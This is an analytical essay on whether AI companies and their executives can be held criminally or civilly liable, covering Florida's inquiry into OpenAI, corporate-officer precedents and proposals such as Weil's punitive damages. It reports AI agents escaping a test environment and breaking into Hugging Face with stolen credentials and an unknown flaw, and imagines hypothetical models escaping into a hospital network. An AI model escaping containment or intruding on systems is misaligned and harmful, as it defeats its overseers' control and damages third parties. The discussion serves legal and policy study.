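Uthmeier would not need to prove that anyone wanted the shooting if he charged manslaughter by "culpable negligence", which Florida courts equate with reckless disregard for human life. Law professors told AFP that recklessness or negligence was the most plausible basis for a charge, according to NDTV's *Can ChatGPT Be Charged In A Murder?* (2026).

A Michigan case shows that a jury can convict on this basis even when someone else did the killing. James and Jennifer Crumbley bought their teenage son a gun days before he killed four students in 2021. Prosecutors accused them of ignoring the risk although he was struggling with his mental health, and both are serving 10 to 15 years (Sanchez, 2025, *‘It’s all about what was known and when’*). An appeals court had let the case go to trial because a jury could find the son's crime foreseeable.

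The Crumbleys knew their son, whereas OpenAI says it could not have known what Ikner planned. Knowing that some users are violent is much weaker evidence than a warning about one of them, so a company that had received such a warning would be in a worse position. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) cites a February Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged gunman in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months before the attack without telling the police. Even then, a prosecutor who wanted to punish the company for its silence would have to show that it had a legal duty to speak.

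Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough. Mondaq's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* draws a comparison with a recent civil case in New Mexico, in which jurors found Meta liable after seeing evidence that it had repeatedly been warned about harm to children and had kept the design choices that caused it. Florida has subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on threats and on reporting crime, along with organisation charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. The published requests do not include private messages or risk assessments, where the evidence Tokson describes would most likely be, but prosecutors could use the charts to decide whose messages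 to request next.

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, expects the state to have difficulty establishing criminal liability. He also worries that if a company could be taken to court for missing a killer, it would have a strong reason to monitor all its users and guess which were dangerous. Brandon Garrett of Duke University prefers regulation to prosecution.

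A conviction would also cost OpenAI little directly. Manslaughter carries up to 15 years in prison in Florida, but a company can't be imprisoned. The maximum fine is ordinarily $10,000, although a judge can impose up to twice what the offender gained or the victim lost. Tokson thinks the damage to the company's reputation would matter more than the sentence.

By 1 December 2026 Florida had announced no charges against OpenAI or its staff. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that Ikner's lawyers were in court that day to argue over their request for the state's evidence from the investigation. His murder trial is due to start on 8 June 2027, and the state is seeking the death penalty. The more prosecutors blame ChatGPT for the attack, the more they help the defence argue that Ikner deserves a lighter sentence. Uthmeier seems to doubt that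 present law is enough. In September he said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes, according to News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Unlike the crime that ChatGPT's user allegedly planned and committed, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had no human planner. The agents escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, the Associated Press reports. The state says that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted more than two days, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

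A person who did this would almost certainly have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences could apply to an intrusion like this one:

| Offence | State of mind towards the break-in or the code sent | State of mind towards the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information without authorisation | Intentional | No damage needed |
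| Damaging a computer by sending it code or commands | Knowing | Intentional |
| Breaking in and recklessly causing damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Breaking in and causing damage and loss | Intentional | None required |

The break-in is easy to prove, but a prosecutor would struggle to name a defendant who intended it, because OpenAI's staff meant the agents to stay inside the test. In 1986, Congress changed the state of mind required for the crime of obtaining information from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and the Senate committee explained that the result must have been the person's "conscious objective". An engineer who thought an agent might escape but hoped it wouldn't did not have that objective.

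The recklessness standard in the table does not solve the problem, because it applies only to the damage a hacker causes after getting in. Somebody must still have broken in on purpose.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread through security flaws and crashed machines across the early internet. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. If a Northfield engineer ordered N5 to break into a real company, the engineer would be guilty for the same reason, even if the model went further than expected. Federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it in person, so it would be no defence that the model carried out the break-in.

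Prosecutors might try to treat the AI agents as employees and apply *New York Central* to them. Just Security's guide says this kind of liability will become increasingly likely as companies let AI systems make decisions. It cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given about fares. But that was a small civil claim for negligence, which requires no guilty mind. To convict OpenAI of hacking, a court would have to hold that a model can intend a crime and that it acted partly for OpenAI's benefit. American agency law has so far treated computer programs as tools that people use. A court that abandoned this view in a criminal case would be extending an offence retroactively, which judges generally refuse to do.

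A company that kept testing after many escapes would have a weaker defence, but would not necessarily have criminal intent. Courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out, so a manager who switched off monitoring to avoid learning of break-ins might face criminal liability. A manager who ran inadequate monitoring in good faith would not be guilty of hacking. A manager who responded too slowly would not be guilty either, unless they had decided to let the intrusion continue.

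### Crimes with no human culprit

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) define a "Hard AI Crime" as a case in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person, but no identifiable human is criminally to blame. Sometimes nobody was at fault. Other times, so many people contributed, or the system is so hard to explain, that nobody can fairly trace the harm to one person.

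Abbott and Sarch start with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online black market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases. That case was fairly easy because the artists had sent the program to a black market. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a version that buys necessities for student rooms. It learns from users that other websites are cheaper and that people use the word "necessities" loosely. It then buys Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen, so prosecuting them would mean punishing them for bad luck.

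Some scholars would punish the AI itself. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, argues that any entity that meets all the requirements of an offence can be liable for it, just as companies are. Abbott and Sarch reject the idea, though they take the comparison seriously. Courts already convict companies for harm that comes from bad procedures and can't easily be reduced to one employee's wrongdoing, and a conviction can express public condemnation and deter other developers. But they think punishing AI would require radical legal changes, confuse people about what guilt means, and encourage claims that an entity that can be punished should also have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that governs people, and wider civil liability.

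The intrusion into Hugging Face may not be a Hard AI Crime, because humans will be to blame if California proves that OpenAI's staff ignored signs of earlier escapes. The staff would still not be guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because they would have been reckless and the Act requires an intentional break-in. Congress could make that recklessness a crime without treating a machine as a criminal.

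### Civil investigations that look like criminal ones

Investigators can subpoena a company without suspecting it of a crime. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, but the lawsuit that followed is civil. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, but that inquiry is also civil.

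The Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and testimony, sue for an injunction and in some circumstances obtain money. It does not have to prove intent, so a false claim about a model's safety can be deceptive even if the company believed it. The commission cannot charge anyone with a crime, but it can send what it finds to the Justice Department. Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution can file criminal charges itself.

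A civil investigation can lead to a criminal charge if someone lies to the investigators or destroys evidence. Prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen with obstruction, and they could prove the same charge against an AI company without having to explain to a jury how a model works. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. Lawyers often dispute whether an answer is complete, and an incomplete answer is a crime only if somebody gave it corruptly.

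### Charging the risk itself

Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits a misdemeanour by recklessly doing something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Defendants have usually fired guns near people or driven dangerously. The section presumes recklessness when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, but it covers any other reckless conduct that creates the same danger.

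The Code calls a person reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Suppose Northfield's chief executive says in an interview that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing most people, and the next morning approves another six months of training for N6. Amodei and other real executives have given warnings of this kind.

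A 10 per cent chance of mass death is substantial by any ordinary standard. Courts have convicted people over much less likely disasters when the consequences were terrible. After a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people in 1942, Massachusetts convicted its owner of manslaughter over its blocked and locked exits, although a fire on any given night was unlikely. But the executive was talking about the whole of AI, so the prosecutor couldn't simply present the 10 per cent figure to the jury as the risk of N6 and would have to prove how much danger comes from N6 itself. If Northfield's rivals are equally advanced, stopping N6 might reduce the total danger by very little. That is not a complete defence, since two people who race their cars down a street both endanger pedestrians and neither can blame the other.

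A court decides whether the risk is justifiable by weighing it against the purpose of the conduct. The executive would point to the diseases that AI might cure and the danger of leaving the field to careless competitors. The executive would add that the government knows what Northfield is doing, buys its products and has refused to stop it. Everyone else's lack of consent is a strong moral reply, but a jury would in effect be deciding whether the country should allow frontier AI, which Congress has debated but not settled.

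The interview is most useful for proving conscious disregard. Defendants can usually claim they never thought of the danger, but this executive described it on the record. Spending on safety would not by itself be a defence, because someone can take precautions and still knowingly run too large a risk. The executive could reply, though, that N6 in particular seemed safe enough after testing, and that belief, if sincere, would defeat the charge even if it was wrong. A rival who had never thought about the danger could not be guilty of recklessness, so the offence is easiest to prove against executives who have spoken openly about the risks.

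The prosecution would have most trouble proving a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do. Jurors would compare the executive with the heads of other frontier laboratories, all of whom train models. A whole industry can be reckless, but the prosecutor would have to persuade the jury that hundreds of engineers, investors and officials had misjudged that standard.

Judges have other reasons to hesitate. People should be able to tell in advance what is a crime, and nobody has been told that training a model is one. Experts disagree widely about the danger, so a jury that has heard respectable witnesses on both sides will find it hard to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors know from experience what drunk driving can do, but they have no past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk. A broad reading of the law would also let any county prosecutor charge the developers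 of a new vaccine or reactor based on a frightening theory.

Supporters of prosecution can answer part of this. Legislators wrote a general offence so that they would not have to list every dangerous act, and a person who invents a new way to endanger strangers should not escape liability for the first attempt. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was a substantial risk, which is easier than proving that the disaster would have happened. Somebody who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head is guilty even if the chamber is empty. But everyone can agree on the risk in that case because the number of chambers is known. Until researchers can show a similarly agreed basis for estimating the risk from N6, an endangerment charge for training it would probably fail.

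A charge over a particular test would be stronger. Suppose engineers tell Northfield's chief executive that N5 has escaped twice and entered a hospital's network, and the executive orders another test the next day in the same environment. The danger is now specific, the fix is known, and a careful manager would have waited.

The closest precedent is *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which the defendant's two large dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco. The dogs had threatened people or other animals, or got out of control, about 30 times before, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. California's supreme court held that awareness of endangering life could support a murder conviction. Manufacturers have done better in court. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980 over a fuel-tank fire that killed three people in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that its executives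 had known of the defect. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme.

The available charges also depend on where the executive works. New York has a general offence of reckless endangerment, and Florida punishes exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence. Texas, where companies are building large data centres, has a similar offence but requires the danger to be "imminent", which would exclude most theories about N6. California, where most of the frontier companies are based, has no such general offence. A prosecutor there could charge a company with maintaining a public nuisance, which is a misdemeanour, but an executive convicted of it would ordinarily face at most six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

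## Holding executives personally liable

If a jury convicted Northfield of manslaughter, that verdict would not make its chief executive guilty. Under *New York Central*, a company is liable for its employees' crimes, but the case does not make managers liable for the company's crimes. To convict the chief executive too, a prosecutor must normally prove that the executive committed the offence, ordered it or deliberately helped. For a few offences, the responsible corporate officer doctrine lets the prosecutor prove much less.

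### A drug wholesaler, a grocer and two egg producers

The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president of a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were adulterated or misbranded, which made them illegal under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The jury convicted Dotterweich without proof that he knew about those shipments, but could not agree on a verdict for the company.

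Five of the nine justices upheld the conviction. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Act does not require "awareness of some wrongdoing" and covers everyone who has "a responsible share" in the illegal transaction. The public is helpless against a bad drug, he reasoned, but the people who sell it can at least find out what the law requires of them. He left juries to decide which managers have a responsible share. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that the Act did not mention corporate officers.

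The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse the next year, and again in March 1972 after a partial clean-up. Park said that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates and that he could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

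Under *Park*, the prosecution must prove that the defendant had the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and failed to do so. The title of chief executive is not enough. An officer who was "powerless" to prevent the violation is not guilty, and once the officer presents evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Philadelphia letter weakened Park's defense because it had warned him that his system of delegation was failing, and largely the same people handled sanitation in Baltimore.

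The U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that no executive could fully control daily conditions in Acme's 874 shops, but thought an executive could keep its 16 warehouses clean. The same distinction would apply to Northfield. Its chief executive cannot check the millions of answers N4 gives each day, but could make sure a few test environments have no route to the internet, especially after a first escape.

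Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison. Jack DeCoster, who owned the Iowa company Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, were each sentenced to three months in prison and fined $100,000 after their eggs gave an estimated 56,000 people salmonella in 2010. Both had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the government accepted that neither knew the eggs were contaminated. But inspectors had found manure piled to the rafters, the company had repeatedly failed to test eggs from barns where salmonella had been found, and its employees had bribed a government inspector.

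Business groups argued on appeal that due process forbids prison for an offence that requires no fault, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), two of three judges upheld the sentences because the DeCosters had been negligent. One of the two wrote separately that *Park* itself requires negligence. The dissenting judge noted that no rule had required the company to test its eggs until July 2010.

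The majority also relied on the punishment being light, since three months was short and a misdemeanour conviction would not make the DeCosters felons. A legislature therefore could not safely attach long sentences to an offence that requires no guilty mind. The Sanders bill provides for 20-year sentences, but it avoids this problem by requiring recklessness.

### Why the doctrine does not yet cover AI development

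A prosecutor can use the doctrine only if there is an underlying offence. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act both include "any responsible corporate officer" among the people who can be guilty, and both punish negligence. A negligent violation of the Clean Water Act carries up to a year in prison and a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 a day, according to a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon cites the case of a railway construction manager who was convicted after a contractor punctured an oil pipeline in Alaska, even though the manager was off duty at the time.

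Lawyers disagree about how broadly the environmental provisions apply. *Ninth Circuit Rejects Narrow Interpretation of "Responsible Corporate Officer"* (1999) describes *United States v. Iverson*, in which the appeals court that covers California held that an officer with authority over the polluting activity can be liable even if the officer never uses that authority. Hartman and De Monaco (1993) say that an officer must actually know of the misconduct to be guilty of an offence that requires a knowing violation. White (2004), in *Responsible Corporate Officers and Section 113(C)(6) of the Clean Air Act*, found that prosecutors rarely used that Act's officer provision.

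No comparable offence covers frontier AI. California enforces its frontier AI law with civil penalties, and the federal hacking statute requires an intentional break-in. The food and drug law covers some medical software, so an executive whose company sold a misbranded diagnostic program might already be at risk of prosecution. That law doesn't cover training N6.

California would be the obvious place to extend the doctrine, because most frontier companies have their headquarters there and the state already has its own version. *Catching the Rabbit* (2010) says that California's version covers a growing list of criminal and civil statutes. Suppose the legislature made it a misdemeanour to test an advanced model in an environment connected to the internet. If inspectors warned Northfield's chief executive about one leak and found another the next year, the case would closely resemble Park's.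 The executive might spend a few months in jail, but Northfield would keep training N6 unless the law also provided for stopping the training.

### Four disasters and who went to prison

Contaminated products from the Peanut Corporation of America killed nine people and sickened hundreds in 2008 and 2009. In emails, its owner, Stewart Parnell, pressed staff to ship peanuts before test results came back, and the company sent customers false safety certificates. In 2014 a jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and shipping adulterated food, and a judge later sentenced him to 28 years in prison. His brother, who brokered sales, got 20 years, and the quality manager got five for obstruction. Prosecutors charged nobody with the deaths, and fraud accounted for most of Parnell's sentence.

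Don Blankenship was chief executive of Massey Energy when an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men in April 2010. Prosecutors built their case partly on subordinates who had pleaded guilty, Blankenship's memos telling managers to put coal production first, and evidence that he received daily reports of safety violations. In 2015 a jury convicted him of a misdemeanour, conspiring to wilfully break mine-safety rules, and acquitted him of the felony charges over false statements about safety. He got the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The company that had bought Massey agreed to pay $209 million, and the government agreed not to prosecute it.

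Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. In 2018, a worn hook about a century old had broken on one of its transmission towers and started the fire that destroyed the town of Paradise, California. The company paid the maximum fine, about $3.5 million. The district attorney did not charge any individuals. The neglect had built up over decades under many managers, which made it very hard to prove that any one of them had caused the deaths.

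The criminal case against Boeing lasted nearly five years and ended without a conviction. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software, but deferred the prosecution in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The department said senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. It prosecuted one employee, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. After a panel blew out of another Boeing jet in 2024, the department said the company had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and the government then agreed to drop the charge in exchange for further payments and safety commitments. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

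The number of deaths did not determine who went to prison. Parnell and Blankenship controlled their companies closely and left a written record of what they knew and wanted. Prosecutors could also point to specific duties, such as telling customers the truth about test results or following mine-ventilation rules. At PG&E and Boeing, responsibility was spread across many people, and the government depended on both companies to keep supplying power and aircraft. A large company can also pay a settlement that Parnell's bankrupt peanut company could not.

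Frontier AI companies resemble Boeing in their size and their value to the government, but their chief executives are much closer to the important decisions. Perhaps a dozen people decide when to start a run like N6, and they discuss it in writing. If they lied to a regulator or an investor about a known escape, a prosecutor could bring the kind of case that convicted Parnell. Honest executives who had been too optimistic would be much safer, because no rules comparable to the mine-safety standards govern what they must do before training a model.

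### Britain's corporate manslaughter law

Before 2008, British prosecutors could convict a company of manslaughter only if they could convict one of its most senior people. They usually failed against large companies. After the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, the case against its operator collapsed because no senior manager was personally guilty. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 lets a jury convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management's conduct was a substantial part of that breach.

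The Act made it easier to convict companies, but not their executives. It allows unlimited fines, but section 18 says that an individual cannot be guilty of helping the company commit the offence. To convict a director, prosecutors must still prove gross negligence manslaughter or a health and safety offence. The first company convicted under the Act, Cotswold Geotechnical, was a small firm that sent a geologist into an unsupported pit. Prosecutors could fairly easily show what its senior management had done, and most companies convicted since have also been small or medium-sized.

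Parts of Australia went further by introducing workplace manslaughter offences. Darryl Slabe, a former policy adviser there who now researches AI liability in Cambridge, led their introduction. He writes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that an officer whose negligence causes a death at work can receive up to 25 years in prison.

### Whether personal liability makes executives more careful

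In 2014, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed the research on deterring corporate crime and found little evidence that punitive laws work by themselves. Results were better where regulators combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. PG&E's record fits this. When the Paradise fire started, the company was already on criminal probation for a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. When the probation ended, the judge who had supervised it called PG&E "a continuing menace to California".

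But PG&E's managers never faced prison, and there is some evidence that people take fewer risks when they bear the losses themselves. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied bank managers in nineteenth-century New England, where new marriage-property laws shielded some family assets from creditors, but only for managers who married after the change. Their banks took on more debt and lost more in the depression of the 1870s than banks whose managers had married earlier.

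Those bankers stood to lose money, and creditors were likely to pursue them. Prosecutions of executives are rare, so the threat of prison may have less effect. It should do least to prevent the disaster that campaigners fear most. An executive who accepts a 10 per cent chance that N6 kills everyone, including the executive's own children, is very unlikely to stop for fear of a trial that could take place only if everyone survived. Personal liability is more likely to prevent smaller accidents, by giving executives a reason to read the incident reports and fix the test environment.

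### Five proposals for criminal liability

Two proposals target executives personally. The economist Dean Baker argues in a Common Dreams column that prosecutors should treat AI executives like drunk drivers, and the political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed an international crime of endangering humanity. Other proposals target companies. Slabe wants a new corporate offence of failing to prevent harm. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would treat an AI's act as the act of the company that controls it. Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes.

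| Proposal | Act | State of mind | Defendant | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe | An AI system causes harm above a set level | None to prove, but reasonable precautions are a defence | The company that developed and deployed it | Conviction, supervised reform, possibly withdrawal of the model |
| Diamantis | Whatever existing crime the AI's conduct matches | Inferred from patterns of harmful conduct | The company that controls the AI and benefits | The existing penalty for that crime |
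| Baker | Pressing ahead without safeguards and causing harm | Knowing the danger | Companies and their executives | Heavy damages, prison |
| Uthmeier | An AI product aids a crime | Not yet specified | Companies with "practical control" | Fines, payments to victims, a court monitor, suspension in Florida |
| McKinnon | Conduct fit to bring about humanity's near extinction | Intent or recklessness | Individuals | Prison |

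Slabe adapts a British law, in force since 2025, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. His version needs no underlying crime. Prosecutors would have to prove only that the company's AI caused serious harm, and the company would then have to prove it had taken reasonable precautions. The AI must have been deployed, but "deployment" includes internal use, so the offence would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in if the damage was large enough. It is less clear whether it would cover an escape during training, like OpenAI's in September, because a half-trained model may not count as being in use.

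An obvious objection is that a defendant should not have to prove its innocence. Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. He cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as American precedents, but in *Park* the prosecution kept the burden of proof. The Supreme Court did let states make defendants prove some defences in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), so a carefully drafted statute might survive a constitutional challenge. Slabe does not expect many convictions. Britain's similar bribery offence has often led to settlements. Rolls-Royce, for example, agreed to pay £497 million in 2017, and prosecutors later closed their investigation of individuals at the company without charging anyone.

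Diamantis's approach would need no new list of crimes. A post on an AI safety forum, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, similarly proposes that courts ask whether the AI itself had intent. On that view, OpenAI itself hacked Hugging Face when its AI did. One commenter replied that if his dog bit someone, he should pay the medical bills, but it would be "deranged" to treat him as though he had done the biting. The post's author thinks an AI is more like an employee than a dog. But another commenter doubted that prosecutors would charge OpenAI even if a human employee had done the hacking, since they seldom charge a company over one junior person's misconduct. Slabe objects that the rule ignores a company's precautions, so a careful laboratory would be as guilty as a careless one.

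Another commenter on the post argues that if guilt depends on negligence, a company has a reason not to look for dangers, because whatever it finds could become evidence against it. Slabe's offence partly addresses this by requiring the company to prove that it was diligent. Northfield could hardly do so if it had never tested N5 for the ability to escape.

Baker thinks existing law is enough if state prosecutors use it. The disasters he describes include an AI hacking a city's traffic lights and causing fatal crashes, and an AI falsifying drug-trial data. He concedes that each is extremely unlikely, but argues that there are so many possible disasters of this size that one will probably happen. He wants Altman and Musk to know that they "may have to spend much of the rest of their lives in prison".

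The comparison with drunk driving is weaker than it looks. Legislatures made drunk driving an offence, set a blood-alcohol limit and let the police arrest a driver who has not hit anyone, but none has set a comparable limit for AI tests. Baker's examples also all involve harm that has already happened. He could reply that courts punished reckless driving long before breath tests existed. That would support a charge over a test environment that had leaked before, but a general charge for building frontier AI would face the same difficulties as a charge of reckless endangerment.

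Uthmeier's plan grew out of his investigation of OpenAI. He acknowledged in September that you "can't lock up a company behind bars", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), and said his office was examining how much executives knew. But the penalties he listed all fall on companies. Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that they would apply to any company that controls a product's design, training, deployment or safety settings, including social media platforms that use chatbots.

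FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* notes that Uthmeier had not said when a chatbot "participates" in a crime or what legal standard would apply. If a truthful answer about a building's busiest hours counted as participation, companies would have to refuse many innocent questions. Uthmeier says ChatGPT's exchanges with the accused Florida State gunman should at least have prompted a call to the police. A narrow duty to report specific threats would be easier to defend than liability for every crime a chatbot helps with. Florida's legislature will not consider a bill before March unless the governor calls a special session, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

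McKinnon published her proposal in 2017, mainly with climate change in mind. She calls the crime "postericide" and defines it as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. Prosecutors could bring charges before anyone died, which answers the objection that punishment for extinction always comes too late. If governments added the crime to the International Criminal Court's treaty, the court could sentence offenders to up to 30 years in prison, or life in extreme cases.

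Judges would then have to decide which conduct is "fit" to end humanity, and experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of ten or more. McKinnon's supporters can argue that recklessness depends partly on the danger the defendant foresaw, and several chief executives have publicly described the dangers they foresee. But the prosecution would still have to show that the danger was real. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court, so it would have little chance of arresting the people who run frontier laboratories. The proposal would have more effect if those two countries wrote the offence into their own law as part of a treaty on AI.

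### Punitive damages as the civil alternative

Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses because some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. He told Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. He would add the expected cost of uninsurable disasters to the damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

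In his example, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1 million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion. If the company could expect ten smaller accidents from the same kind of risk, it would owe about $8.1 billion in punitive damages for each, on top of ordinary compensation.

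Weil would also make developers strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Northfield might then delay N6 until it had better safety tools, even if no official knew which tools it needed. Criminal law cannot easily do this, because a prosecutor must identify an offence and a jury must be sure of guilt. Weil's scheme requires only rough estimates of risk. Juries would hear rival experts and make mistakes, but Weil thinks companies would still have the right incentive as long as juries did not consistently guess too high or too low.

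American law does not yet allow awards like these. Juries can award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. An accident that did $5 million of harm would normally support at most $45 million in punitive damages. Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did.

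The money would come from Northfield and its insurers, so its chief executive might lose shares and a job but would not go to prison. The scheme also depends on a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. If there had been an offence to charge, a prosecutor could have pursued it without Hugging Face's consent.

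## The trials of German industrialists after 1945

A law passed after an AI disaster normally couldn't be used to punish people for the training that led to it. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US expects the survivors to punish those responsible anyway. She cites the precedent of Nuremberg, the German city where the Allies tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War and where American judges later tried the heads of three industrial firms.

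### Who has made the comparison

In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore imagines a "warning shot", an AI disaster that kills enough people to cause a worldwide pause but leaves most of humanity alive. She predicts that the public would then want someone to answer for it, and suggests "The Berkeley trials, perhaps". If executives plead that building superintelligence was legal, she replies that defendants at Nuremberg made the same plea. She also expects executives to blame competition from China or from less careful companies. She calls this the "Anthropic Defense" ("the counterfactual made me do it") and thinks it no better than "just following orders".

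Few others have made the comparison so directly, and it mostly appears in scattered remarks. Elmore's post is a short warning to people in the industry and does not discuss the cases. The strongest version of the comparison would be that a model has killed thousands of people, and Northfield's emails show that its executives expected something of the kind and carried on. The executives killed nobody themselves, but neither did the steel magnates Friedrich Flick and Alfried Krupp, and the judges at Nuremberg sent both to prison.

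### The main tribunal and the later American trials

In August 1945 Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the London Charter, which created the International Military Tribunal. It could try individuals for crimes against peace (planning or waging aggressive war), war crimes and crimes against humanity, and for conspiracy. The judges said their authority came from Germany's unconditional surrender, which let the victors govern the country and make law for it. In their 1946 judgment they wrote that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities," and they convicted 19 men and acquitted three.

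The prosecutors at the main Nuremberg trial had wanted an industrialist among the defendants. They indicted Gustav Krupp, the head of the family firm, but he was too ill to appear and the judges refused to let them substitute his son Alfried. The defendant closest to business was Hjalmar Schacht, a banker who had arranged financing for German rearmament. The tribunal acquitted him because rearming was not a crime in itself, and the prosecution had not proved that he knew Hitler was planning wars of aggression. An AI executive's lawyers could cite that ruling to argue that building something dangerous is different from joining a plan to misuse it.

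The industrialists came before different courts. *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law* (Heller, 2011) describes how American forces had detained nearly 100,000 Germans by late 1945 and needed a way to try the worst of them. That December, the four occupying powers enacted Control Council Law No. 10, which let each power hold trials in its own zone. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor and a Supreme Court justice, wanted to go home, and one of his deputies, Telford Taylor, took over the job. Taylor left most ordinary members of Nazi organisations to denazification, the programme that screened Germans for Nazi involvement.

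Taylor at first expected a second international trial with many industrialists and financiers among the defendants. That trial never took place, so he prosecuted them before American judges in Nuremberg. Some of Jackson's staff had thought the economic case was a distraction. One of them, Robert Storey, believed it would "make us all look silly", as Heller recounts.

### Flick, IG Farben and Krupp

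| Trial | Defendants | Convicted | Sentences | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flick, 1947 | 6 | 3 | 2½ to 7 years | Flick free in 1950 |
| IG Farben, 1947–48 | 23 | 13 | 1½ to 8 years | All free by the early 1950s |
| Krupp, 1947–48 | 12 | 11 | Nearly 3 to 12 years | Krupp free in 1951, property returned |

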